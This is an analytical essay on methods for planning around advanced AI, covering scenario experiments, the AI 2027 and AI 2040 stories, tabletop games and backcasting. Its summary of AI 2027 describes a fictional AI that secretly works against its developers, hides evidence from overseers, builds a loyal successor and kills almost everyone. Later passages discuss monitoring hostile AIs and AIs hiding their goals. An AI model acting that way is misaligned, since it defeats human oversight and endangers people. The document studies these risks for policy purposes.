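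A field experiment by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, published in 2015, comes closer to real planning. Transport professionals judged long-term investments before and after using scenarios. Their opinion of an investment tended to rise or fall with its usefulness in the scenario they had just considered, while their confidence did not change in any consistent direction. After working with several scenarios, they leaned towards more flexible investments. Flexibility is often wise under deep uncertainty, but it costs money, and the experiment could not show whether the flexible choices would turn out better decades later.

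Practitioners can reply that these experiments measure the wrong thing. Wack wanted to change what Shell's managers noticed, so that they would recognise a crisis early and have already thought about how to respond. The Government Office for Science says scenarios "expose blind spots" and challenge assumptions. On this view, a workshop that makes everyone's probability estimates slightly less accurate could still be worthwhile if it uncovers a danger nobody had planned for.

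The reply is reasonable and testable. A government could randomly assign some policy teams to a scenario exercise and others to an ordinary review of the same length. Independent judges who didn't know which teams had done the exercise could then count the serious risks each plan covered, including some that appeared in none of the scenarios. Those extra risks matter most, because teams that study five vivid futures might focus on those five and overlook other risks.

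## What does one detailed story add, and where does it mislead?

A set of scenarios gives each future a few pages, so its writers can skip many of the steps between today and the ending. Skipped steps are easier to notice in a single long story, because readers expect to learn who did what, when and why. The AI Futures Project has written two such stories. AI 2027 was a forecast, and AI 2040 is mainly a recommendation.

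### How the team wrote AI 2027

According to the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, the team wrote the scenario without aiming for a particular ending. It began with the present and wrote the first period, up to mid-2025. It then treated that period as settled, asked what would happen next, and continued until it reached an ending. It scrapped the draft and started again many times, until it had a story it found plausible.

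With this method, each period depends on the ones before it. In the story, AI speeds up the leading company's work on algorithms by 50% in early 2026 and triples its pace by January 2027, and each gain makes the next model arrive sooner. If the first figure is too high, the later dates are probably too early.

To get the story's numbers, the team built separate models of computing power, of when AI would automate research, and of how fast progress would then be. It wrote and revised the models and the story together, so the models aren't independent evidence that the story is right. The team also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems.

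The story splits in October 2027. Researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, have found circumstantial signs that their best AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the ending the team wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, the successor wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice, and in mid-2030 AI kills almost everyone. The last paragraph looks ahead to 2035.

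The team then wrote a more hopeful ending from the same branching point. In it, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker system that reasons in readable English, works out how to give such systems the right goals, and then builds stronger ones again. Kokotajlo and Lifland stop this ending around 2030 and leave open whether the committee gives up its power. They recommend neither ending and think the hopeful one relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

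The team knew it could only guess at the strategy of AI systems more capable than people, but it wrote down specific moves anyway. If the story had said only that the AI would find some way to win, readers would have had little to examine.

### What the detail exposes

Writing out the steps can show that an argument depends on weaker assumptions than people thought. For example, many people doubt that an AI could talk officials into giving up control. *AI 2027* also treats this as uncertain, so in its race ending the AI does only ordinary lobbying. It gives useful advice, trades favours and keeps alarming evidence from the committee. *AI 2027* notes that the story would still make sense if the AI were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Someone who rejects the ending therefore needs a different reason, such as a belief that the company's tests would have caught the AI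 earlier.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes using stories to test policies. Someone who favours a policy writes a plausible story in which it succeeds. At each point they ask what would happen next, and whether every government and company in the story is acting in its own best interests. If the policy succeeds only because somebody ignores an obvious advantage, the writer has found a weakness in the policy.

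Legal liability for AI companies is one of the project's examples. Suppose Congress made AI developers strictly liable for harm in 2026, and events then followed AI 2027. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain must choose between using an AI it distrusts and letting its Chinese rival overtake it. Liability may have prevented some risky products before then, but it does little to change this choice, because there may be no working court to sue in if the company loses control of the AI.

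Retraining schemes for displaced workers do badly for a different reason. In earlier waves of automation, people moved into work that machines couldn't do. In a story with AGI, office workers might move into manual trades or jobs where customers want a human, but the writer then has to say how many such jobs exist and how soon automated researchers will produce capable robots. For "Beat China to AGI", the project borrows an even simpler question from the writer Gwern, which is what America would do with a one-year lead if it won.

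The test also changed the project's plans. While drafting AI 2040, the team wanted America and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. The team then noticed that much of the technology for checking such an agreement didn't exist, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. Developing it became one of the team's policy priorities.

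Passing the test doesn't show that a policy is good. The project compares a scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid, which lets the client reject hopeless designs but doesn't win the contract by itself. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the result depends on the story. Liability, for example, could do a lot of good if the main danger is criminals misusing AI products, since the courts would still be there afterwards. The project accepts this and says smaller measures needn't solve the whole problem.

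One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim, citing recent American tariffs. If that's right, a story in which every leader follows the national interest will be tidier than what actually happens.

### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would also suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first and adds a condition. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47 percent, compared with 0.14 percent for the first. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which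 made it easier to imagine.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. About 85 percent of students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Some critics think the students read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". People also make the mistake less often when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. But the misreading can't explain the Poland result, because no forecaster saw both options.

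A long scenario joins many events in this way. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35 percent

At 80 percent a step, it is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11 percent

AI 2027 has far more than ten steps, many of them tied to a particular month, so events have almost no chance of following it exactly. Its writers at AI Futures Project know this, and they warn that people who write a story in great detail may overestimate its likelihood because they find it easy to imagine.

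Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also produce an estimate that is much too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles that Donald Trump would have to clear to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance of clearing each one, which multiplies to about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared the first three hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fourth should be higher. For the same reason, if AI has already automated most programming, a forecaster should think it more likely that AI will soon automate research.

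The product also covers only one path, while a broad conclusion can be true on many. Suppose a ten-step story has an 11 percent chance, and that in this story governments react too late. Suppose they also react too late in 55 percent of the other ways events could go. The chance that they react too late is then:

0.11 + 0.89 × 0.55 ≈ 0.60, or 60 percent

A story can therefore teach people something useful without being likely. Engineers drive a car into a flat wall at 35 miles an hour to find out whether the seat belt holds, though they don't expect many real crashes to look like that. In AI 2027, a company keeps using an AI it has reason to distrust, because a rival is close behind and the evidence is ambiguous. That could happen in many futures, though the 6–4 vote is specific to this story.

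Readers don't always remember the parts of a detailed story that apply most widely. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to AI 2027 saying that it didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive. The project had named the story after a single year, so people had understandably taken that year as the main claim.

### Letting several people produce the story

A team writing a scenario alone may give every character the team's view of the world. Role-play exercises reduce this problem by giving each part to a different person. One player might act as the American president, another as the head of an AI company and a third as the AI. The AI Futures Project uses such exercises partly because players pursue the interests of their roles, so they notice opportunities a single writer might miss.

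There is some evidence that acting out a situation helps predict its outcome. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green disguised real conflicts and had students act them out. About 60 percent of the time, the students reached the same decision as the real parties. People who only read the descriptions, including experts in game theory, picked the right decision about a third of the time, not much better than chance. However, these disputes were between people and had a short list of possible outcomes, and an exercise about AGI has neither advantage.

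*Intelligence Rising*, a game that originated with researchers at the University of Cambridge, has teams play governments and AI companies over several rounds. The teams choose research projects and policies, and facilitators decide the results. In a 2024 review of 43 games, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported that races between teams tended to be destabilising, and that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete.

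RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises use a format it developed in the early 1990s for nuclear threats. Players first deal with a future emergency, then return to the present and discuss what the government should have done beforehand. In one exercise, *Robot Insurgency*, they act as senior American officials during cyberattacks of unclear origin. The main difficulty was working out who, or what, was responsible. A threat of retaliation may deter a hostile state, but it makes little sense against AI systems that nobody controls. The exercise pointed to a need for better ways to trace such attacks and for plans to keep essential services running.

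Findings from these games are better for spotting problems than for estimating how often they'd occur. The designers decide what technology exists and which actions are possible, so 43 games with similar rules are not 43 independent tests. A person also plays the AI, and they can suggest what a cunning rival might do but can't act out a strategy that only a superintelligence could think of.

### AI 2040 as a story that continues past 2030

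AI 2040: Plan A, published in July 2026, applies these methods to a future its writers want. AI Futures Project assumes that AI companies will probably build systems smarter than people within one to ten years, and that whoever leads the race will have only a small lead and won't slow down alone. It also assumes that if the race continues, either people will lose control of the AI, or a tiny group will control it and be able to take over the world.

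The plan's central step is an agreement between America and China that each side can verify. Both governments would direct all new AI chips to data centres that the other side can inspect, and trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use. *Introducing Plan A* gives the team's estimate that tracing would find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. Devices in the data centres would show each side what the other was doing, and companies would have to publish their AI research. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

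| Year | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029 | America and China make their agreement |
| 2030 | Superintelligence would have arrived without it |
| Early 2030s | Companies build stronger AI, up to a limit that both governments raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Governments halt progress at about the level of the best human experts |
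| Late 2030s | AI researchers make alignment a mature science, and people begin to trust the AIs |
| 2040 | AIs receive the final say over nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

During the halt, huge numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment. Because some of them may be hostile, they work in sealed data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. The writers don't expect these safeguards to contain a superintelligence, so the governments stop before building one.

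The writers have several reasons for not waiting much longer. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse within a few decades. China or America might use the missing 1.5 percent of chips for a secret project, which the writers think would need more than ten years to become decisive. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually someone could train a dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide.

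Economic growth could also break the agreement. If America's output grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of America's output to China's would grow by a factor of 2.5/2 = 1.25 each year, or about ninefold in ten years. The governments therefore limit the fastest growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

The longer the agreement lasts, the more dangerous its collapse becomes, because the world will have far more chips than in 2029. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The plan addresses this with "mutually assured compute destruction", which means that if the agreement fails, the data centres built since it began are destroyed. This should return everyone to roughly where they started.

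#### What the writers recommend and what they predict

The project recommends the agreement but doesn't expect governments to adopt it. It does predict what would follow if they did, so a reader can accept the policy and dispute the growth figures, or the reverse. In the story, America is also unusually wise, while other countries act in their own interests and try to cheat when they would benefit.

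The project sketches four other plans more briefly, which the blogger thezvi (2026) summarises in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In Plan B, America sabotages foreign AI projects to gain time. In Plan C, it uses up its lead over China, roughly as in AI 2027 but with more awareness of the danger. In Plan D, it races to superintelligence, which thezvi considers close to the present course. In Plan S, governments shut down development of more advanced AI. The project takes Plan S seriously, and one of its members told a critic that it might be better than Plan A. The project prefers Plan A because it thinks a complete shutdown would be harder to agree on and less stable.

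### The main criticisms of Plan A

Some readers' first reaction was that Plan A needs too many unlikely things to go right. The writers put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply about a 4 to 17 percent chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe.

A low probability counts heavily against a forecast but less against a recommendation, which may still be better than the alternatives. It also matters whether the plan needs every step. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the writers, argues that it doesn't, because inspections and open research would help a lot even if governments carried out the rest badly. That is plausible for inspections, but open research without limits on development could help more companies join the race.

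#### *Selective Optimism*

A consultant whom the project had paid to criticise drafts published their remaining objections as *Selective Optimism*. *Selective Optimism* describes AI 2040 as an "optimistic forecast", which makes it hard to tell what the writers want from what they included for realism. thezvi notes that many other readers had the same difficulty. One example is the move from a mature science of alignment in 2038 to AI control in 2040. The consultant would prefer a far slower handover, because most citizens couldn't understand and consent to such a change in two years. They had also advised the team to remove all dates after the agreement.

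Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, replied that a supplement separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. thezvi says the writers would also like a slower handover, and defends the dates by arguing that critics would have mocked a story without any. That is a fair defence of dates inside the story, but putting "2040" in the title repeats the problem with AI 2027, and far more people will see the title than will open a supplement.

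The consultant's second objection is that the story treats a race between America and China as the natural course of events, which could help cause one. Both governments may become cautious for domestic reasons first, as AI upsets the balance between American parties or threatens the Communist Party's control. Larsen answered that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, so a plan has to address it. By the podcast interview in late July, though, Kokotajlo was closer to the consultant's position and thought that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

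The third objection is about speed. AI's test scores have risen much faster than its effects on the world, and the consultant expects this gap to continue, with AI companies gaining power gradually over 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo replied that he had overestimated some effects but underestimated others, including AI companies' revenue. He also argued that faster AI research inside the companies is a real effect, and probably the most important one. If the consultant is right, governments have more time and less reason to accept the plan's drawbacks now.

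#### Would the two governments agree?

Inspections can show whether a country is keeping an agreement, but they can't make it want one. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the plan attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Those are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. But Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a clear American lead as containment.

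Kokotajlo's best answer is that AI threatens the country that owns it in a way nuclear weapons mostly don't. An American president can't easily use warheads to become a dictator, and warheads don't turn on their owners. America might therefore give up its lead to protect itself, but only if its leaders believe they could lose control of their own AI. Many don't believe that now, and in the story a series of alarming events changes their minds.

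#### Too weak or too strict?

Some critics think the plan allows far too much. In the AI Futures Project's launch discussion, one reader warned that open research could lead someone to an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make inspecting large data centres useless. The reader wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as they do with nuclear secrets.

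A member of the project replied that Plan A already tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant noted that secrecy wouldn't stop the American and Chinese governments from running such an algorithm without telling each other. The reader conceded that secrecy would mainly gain time. Nate Soares of MIRI also doubts that the plan would work as written, but thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

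Other critics think the plan is too strict. Naam calls it a recipe for authoritarianism and says its controls violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy. thezvi replies that Naam is comparing the plan with a world in which AI advances freely and nothing goes badly wrong. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the two sides are picturing different futures. The critics are right about the plan's drawbacks if AI remains an ordinary technology, but if superintelligence could arrive by 2030, leaving it to the market also puts freedom at great risk.

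Even people who expect superintelligence soon need a fairly specific belief about how long alignment will take to favour Plan A. The plan's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits if researchers could solve alignment in a few months, and the agreement would probably collapse before they finished if they needed fifty years. Kokotajlo thinks people would probably need more than a decade without AI help, but that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people might finish in a few years. Researchers would first have to make those AIs trustworthy, and hostile AIs might hide their goals until it was too late to stop them. The plan lets governments extend the halt until alignment is solved, but every extra year gives the agreement more time to break down.

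## How does backcasting work, and what happens when the goal is unclear?

A backcast works backward from a goal. Energy researchers developed the method after the oil shocks of the 1970s to plan for futures that existing trends would not produce. AI 2040 also has a goal, but its story runs forward from the present.

In *Energy Strategy* (1976), the physicist Amory Lovins asked where American energy policy was leading, where the country might choose to go instead, and how to find out. He compared two paths over the next fifty years. The first largely extended federal policy, with fast-growing energy use and many more coal and nuclear power stations. The second relied on efficiency and a gradual move to renewable energy. The fifty years ended in October 2026. American energy use has stayed much closer to the second path than to the first, but fossil fuels still supply most of it.

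In Canada, John Robinson built on Lovins's studies and named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). In *Futures under glass* (1990), he proposed using it for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. Goal-led planning, such as the Apollo programme, is older than the name. By the 1990s, practitioners were also involving the people who would have to carry out the plans.

### From a goal to a decision

Versions of the method differ in the number and order of their steps, but most include these five:

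1. State the goal and the constraints.
2. Describe the end state in enough detail that people could tell whether they had reached it.
3. Work backward, asking at each stage what must already be true.
4. Check whether the resources, technology and time would be sufficient.
5. Work out what someone has to do now.

Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, applied a version of this to the Danish region of Zealand. Their goal was for the region to run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. They required that it import no wood or other biomass and keep food production at its current level.

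The feasibility check made saving energy an essential part of the plan. Zealand used 96 petajoules of energy in 2008 (a petajoule is about 278 million kilowatt-hours), and demand was on course to reach 187 by 2050. The region could produce only about 129 petajoules from the renewable sources that the study could measure, so building wind farms and biomass plants would not be enough. But efficiency measures could reduce demand to 75 petajoules. The final design had 41.6 petajoules of surplus electricity to send to the Copenhagen area.

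The study also showed that the region had no significant authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and national agencies would have to carry out the plan.

Backcasting suits structural breaks because it doesn't need past trends to continue. Mander (2008) argues that long-term problems such as climate change require society to move away from its trends, and a method that extends those trends is a poor way to find alternatives. But a backcast relies on beliefs about cause and effect, which a break can overturn. For example, a plan that depends on taxing AI companies in 2045 won't work if governments can no longer make those companies pay.

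The last step is often the weakest. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, found that backcasts often have little connection to present policy. They also note that some studies sketch a path forward from the present with the goal in mind, instead of working backward from the goal.

### Working backward from shared income in 2045

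Suppose a country sets a goal that in 2045, when machines do most of the work, every adult will receive $25,000 a year from the income the machines generate, with or without a job. If the country then produces $100,000 per adult a year, in today's money, the payments would cost a quarter of its output. These figures are invented, but they make the goal definite enough to test.

The income from automated work has to be large enough to pay for this. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes calculations by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter in which the AI sector grows to between 8 and 39 percent of the economy. The payments would exceed the sector's entire output at 8 percent and take almost two-thirds of it at 39 percent. The goal therefore requires automated work to become a very large part of the economy, or total output to grow a lot. If output per adult doubled and the payment stayed the same,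 the cost would fall to an eighth of output.

To receive the money in 2045, people need a claim on this income that the machines' owners can't simply cancel. A tax, a public fund or individually owned shares could provide one. Before a tax can raise anything, officials must know who earns the income and be able to collect from them. Before that, a legislature must pass the tax while voters still have enough influence to demand it. Gradual disempowerment could weaken that influence, but nobody knows how soon, so the 2035 deadline below is a guess.

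Suppose that in 2026 the government is about to promise data-centre owners a twenty-year exemption from tax on their profits. The exemption would last until 2046, a year after the goal's target date. The government would therefore need to shorten it now, or reserve the right to tax income from automated work.

| Link in the chain | Needed by | Necessary or helpful? |
|---|---|---|
| People have an enforceable claim on the income | 2045 | Necessary, though its form can vary |
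| A legislature creates the claim while voters have influence | About 2035 | Necessary |
| Officials can trace the income and collect a share | When a tax begins | Necessary for a tax |
| The government avoids a long tax exemption | 2026 | Necessary for a tax on those profits, unless a later government can cancel the exemption |
| Countries agree on how to tax AI profits | Before a tax begins | Helpful, but perhaps necessary for a country that buys its AI from abroad |
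| The state builds up an investment fund | As early as possible | Helpful, since a tax could replace it |
| Workers retrain | Throughout | Helpful, but it doesn't pay people without jobs |

To tell whether a link is necessary, a planner can remove it and look for another way to reach the goal. The investment fund fails this test because a tax could raise the same money. It would also struggle to do the job alone. If its investments return 5 percent a year after inflation, it needs $500,000 per adult to pay out $25,000 each year. The amount it must save per adult each year, over n years, is:

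25,000 / (1.05ⁿ − 1)

A fund that starts saving in 2027 has 18 years and needs about $17,800 a year for each adult, while one that starts in 2035 needs about $39,800. Starting early more than halves the yearly cost, but even the lower figure is nearly 18 percent of the country's eventual output. Shares in AI companies might grow much faster than 5 percent, but the country would be taking a large risk by relying on that.

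### The RAND and Long Run Institute workshop

The goal in that example, that every adult receives $25,000, is easy to check. At a one-day workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, which uses history to inform present decisions, tried backcasting from the much broader goal of a world in which AI helps people flourish. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop.

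The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each main party. Most already had a connection to one of the organisers. The group had no shared picture of a good future with AI and no time to develop one, so the organisers gave them two such pictures, both set in 2045.

*Rising Choir* describes a decentralised society. There are two humanoid robots per person on average, and they handle more than 95 percent of daily tasks. The world economy is twenty times larger, which would take growth of about 15 percent a year from 2024. An open-source AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people and helps them decide everything from where to put a drinking fountain to what a treaty should contain. Everyone receives a basic income and a basic allowance of computing power. The organisers adapted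 this scenario from a winning entry in a competition run by Existential Hope, a project that promotes positive visions of the future.

*The Singularis* is more centralised. People with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them, and AI systems allocate resources. People work ten hours a week, on community projects, and spend the rest of their time on education, art and other interests. RAND staff wrote this scenario to balance *Rising Choir*.

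#### What the participants discussed

Two groups each took one scenario and spent an hour explaining how the world could have got there. The organisers asked them to imagine they had written a bestselling book in 2045 about AI's unexpected success. They had to say what people did between 2025 and 2030, how later events unfolded, and which surprises helped or got in the way. A journalist who covers AI then interviewed a representative of each group as if they were the book's author.

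The *Rising Choir* group spent much of the morning disputing the scenario. They doubted that a decentralised opinion tool would give enough weight to experts, and pointed out that new technology doesn't always raise productivity. The *Singularis* group made more progress on a path to their scenario, in which patients with chronic diseases demand AI implants, regulators approve them as treatments, and the implants gradually give people abilities that nobody had before. The group then asked who would decide which enhancements to allow, including ones that might make someone a better criminal. They also questioned the ten-hour working week, because some people get satisfaction and status from their jobs.

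Over lunch, historians from the Long Run Institute presented three cases:

| Case | History | Questions about AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Brave New Worlds* | Industrialisation raised output, but also displaced workers and increased inequality | Will AI cause large job losses, and how could governments share the gains more fairly? |
| *Boom and Bust* | Electricity and other technologies took time to raise productivity, and investors created bubbles along the way | Will AI transform growth, and how can investment continue without a bubble? |
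| *Monopoly's Moment and Markets of the Mind* | Large trusts dominated industries and influenced governments, which led to new regulation | How can rules limit monopoly and manipulation without stopping innovation? |

The groups then revised their paths. The *Rising Choir* group discussed how societies might replace institutions designed for the twentieth century, and whether an economic or political shock could push people towards decentralised government. The *Singularis* group concentrated on regulation. They worried that large AI companies might use safety rules to keep out competitors, and that governments and universities had too little expertise to challenge them. In the final session, participants called for new approaches to monopolies, more capable regulators and wider international cooperation.

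#### Did history help?

Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases broadened participants' view and made the discussion more realistic. That may be right, but the workshop had no formal evaluation. The participants had already criticised their scenarios for an hour and heard the other group's report, so their second discussion might have been broader even without the history. The historians had also just described monopolies and weak regulation, so it is less surprising that the group raised both.

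Comparing workshops with and without the historical cases would help settle this. The organisers propose doing so, and surveying participants before and after the event. They would also give participants more data and let them write their own scenarios, which might take a second day. More detailed scenarios might lead to more specific policies. Participants could have recommended stronger competition policy without imagining 2045, and the proceedings don't show which of their proposals either future would require.

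### Working backward from two unwanted futures

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, unions and civil society groups, held a related workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. The co-organiser, the Windfall Trust, studies how societies could share the gains from AI. The 46 participants worked backward from two versions of 2030 based partly on the OECD's scenarios.

Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026) describes two scenarios. In "Slow", AI keeps improving at a decreasing rate and mainly affects office work. More people have unstable incomes or too few hours, but unemployment stays low enough that governments feel little pressure to act. In "Fast", AI and robotics advance rapidly, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and most of the gains go to people who own assets. Tax and welfare systems can't adapt in time.

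This differed from a standard backcast because neither future was a goal. Participants looked for actions to start in 2026 that would improve the outcome in both. They discussed a list of draft proposals in small groups, changed and added to it, and voted.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) reports that the proposals with more support in the American discussions included higher taxes on wealth from AI, wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance and much more training through community colleges and apprenticeships. Participants also favoured public services that don't depend on having a job. They suggested expanding Medicare and Social Security because a new programme might take too long to set up in the Fast future.

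In the discussions about other countries, participants favoured open AI models trained on local data and in local languages. They also wanted governments to require worker protections when buying AI, workers to have a say in how companies use it, and better international data on its effects on jobs.

Participants often disagreed about how to do something that most of them wanted. They agreed that the public should share in AI-generated wealth, but not on the method, and some Americans opposed government stakes in leading AI companies. This fits the income example, where some claim on the wealth is necessary but no particular form of it is. Participants in the global discussions were wary of loans to countries already heavily in debt. They also tended to see training as most useful in the Slow future, while the Americans generally wanted it in both futures.

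Many participants feared that their proposals were too small for the Fast future. The method may have contributed to this, because an action that has to look sensible even if jobs change slowly will often be too modest if they disappear quickly. Expanding an existing programme is a partial answer, since a government can start small and raise the payments later. Another is to plan some large measures for the Fast future alone and accept that they may never be needed.

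### AI Pathways

The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme published two more detailed futures in August 2025, called AI Pathways, which both run to 2035. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts, then revised the drafts in response to feedback.

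In the tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act independently. The aim is to get many of the benefits people expect from AGI without building it. In the other pathway, d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), communities and open networks develop technologies that make society harder to attack or control. For example, local solar and battery systems earn money by serving the main grid, and can disconnect and keep running if the grid fails.

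Because the pathways are detailed, critics can check specific claims. A reader of the launch post objected that batteries were still far too expensive to store several days of power, and that growing food indoors under artificial light is inefficient. The Foresight Institute also arranged forecasting questions about milestones in each pathway, so people can compare the pathways with events as they happen.

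Nearly every expert interviewed for the tool AI report preferred that kind of future, at least in the near term. This surprised the same reader, because only one of 39 people in an earlier survey on the forum had voted to ban AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks independently. A member of the Foresight team replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as temporary. Society could adapt to it first and still develop AGI later. People might have reacted differently to a proposal to keep tool AI forever.

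The pathway also has a practical problem that has grown since 2025. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a tool AI future that relies on coordination to limit agentic AGI. But companies already use AI agents, and at the July 2026 workshop, the strongest pushback in the global discussions was against pausing those agents for review. Participants preferred to deal with risks before deployment. A tool AI plan that starts now may have to persuade companies to give up systems they depend on.

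### Where the method breaks down

Zealand's planners could measure energy in petajoules, but there is no agreed measure of human flourishing. An end state that includes superintelligence is even harder to describe. In *Rising Choir*, regulation and technical limits have prevented AI from becoming AGI. That makes the society easier to picture, but the backcast doesn't show how to reach a good world with more capable AI.

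People who can describe a future may still disagree about whether it is good. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues that shaping the economy starts with knowing the goal, though it accepts that any answer will be subjective. Wilson and colleagues propose separating what people value from the means of getting it. Someone who objects to a ten-hour working week might care about income, status or company, and each suggests a different change to the plan. Separating the two can resolve disputes about means, but it is less useful if one person thinks AI enhancements would improve human life and another thinks they would ruin it.

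An end state may also be unstable. *Rising Choir* lasts only while something prevents anyone from building AGI. In the income example, a new government could abolish the payments in 2046. A planner can partly allow for this by extending the goal to require that the payments survive several changes of government, and then asking who would want to end them and what would stop those people. The planner may then find new links to add, such as constitutional protection or shares that individuals own directly.

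Even a sound path worked out backward from a goal may be hard to follow forward. The planner asks whether a tax law in 2035 could lead to shared income in 2045. It could, but the government might also spend the money on weapons, or the companies might leave. For a set of scenarios about 2090, the futurist Andy Hines and his team worked back to 2060 and then to 2035. They also forecast forward from 2035 to 2060 and compared the results for plausibility. The same check would help with the income plan, especially if a different person did the forward forecast without knowing the intended ending.

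Lempert and colleagues point out that people don't need to agree on a final destination, because imagining several can reveal policies that would help with many of them. For example, a government with more technical expertise could better manage *Rising Choir*, *The Singularis* or a tool AI future. People who want very different futures for 2045 could therefore support the same training and hiring programme now.

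But some near-term choices favour one goal over another. V.O.I.C.E. is open source, so someone aiming for *Rising Choir* might want companies to release powerful AI models for anyone to use and modify. Someone aiming for tool AI might oppose this, because users could turn those models into agents. Planners can start with the steps they agree on, but companies will keep deciding whether to release their models, and they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

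## If the destination is unknown, what can a plan aim at?

Perhaps a plan shouldn't aim at anything beyond superintelligence. If superintelligent AI turns against people, it will take control, and their plans for taxes or space law won't matter. If it does what people want, it will plan better than they can. On this view, people should work on aligning AI now and leave every other long-term problem until AI can help.

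Some researchers already plan this way. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says that one of the main strategies for handling AI risk is to let AIs make strategic decisions and build their own safer successors.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept that some problems can wait for better AI. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, searching without it today mainly helps patients who need a drug before then. Work on nanotechnology can probably wait too. But they argue that other problems can't wait, either because they will arrive before AI can help, chances to deal with them will disappear early, or early choices will determine what kind of help AI gives.

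### Problems that won't wait

A small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country. The group would then control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore democracy.

Laws, treaties and changes of leadership also take years. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagined the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, while people thought and acted at their usual speed. The bombing of Hiroshima would come about three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day. AI might draft a treaty quickly, but politicians would still have to understand and trust it.

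Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose America has an 80 percent chance of winning a race to superintelligence and China has a 20 percent chance. The winner would control everything. Suppose the value each country places on resources grows with their square root, so four times as much is only twice as good.

| | Value to America | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
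| Race, winner takes all | 0.8 × √1 = 0.80 | 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 |
| Agree now to split 80/20 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |

Both countries do better by agreeing now, but once America has won, it can have 1 by breaking the agreement or 0.89 by keeping it. The agreement must therefore bind the winner in advance, which MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge is very hard, though AI might help. If the two governments cared about every unit of resources equally, they would gain nothing from the agreement.

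Early choices also affect who gets AI advice and how good it is. Civil servants working on sensitive subjects often can't use the best models, and changing security and procurement rules takes time. An AI adviser could flatter or challenge a president, and its developers need to decide in advance what it should do if the president gives an order that may violate the constitution.

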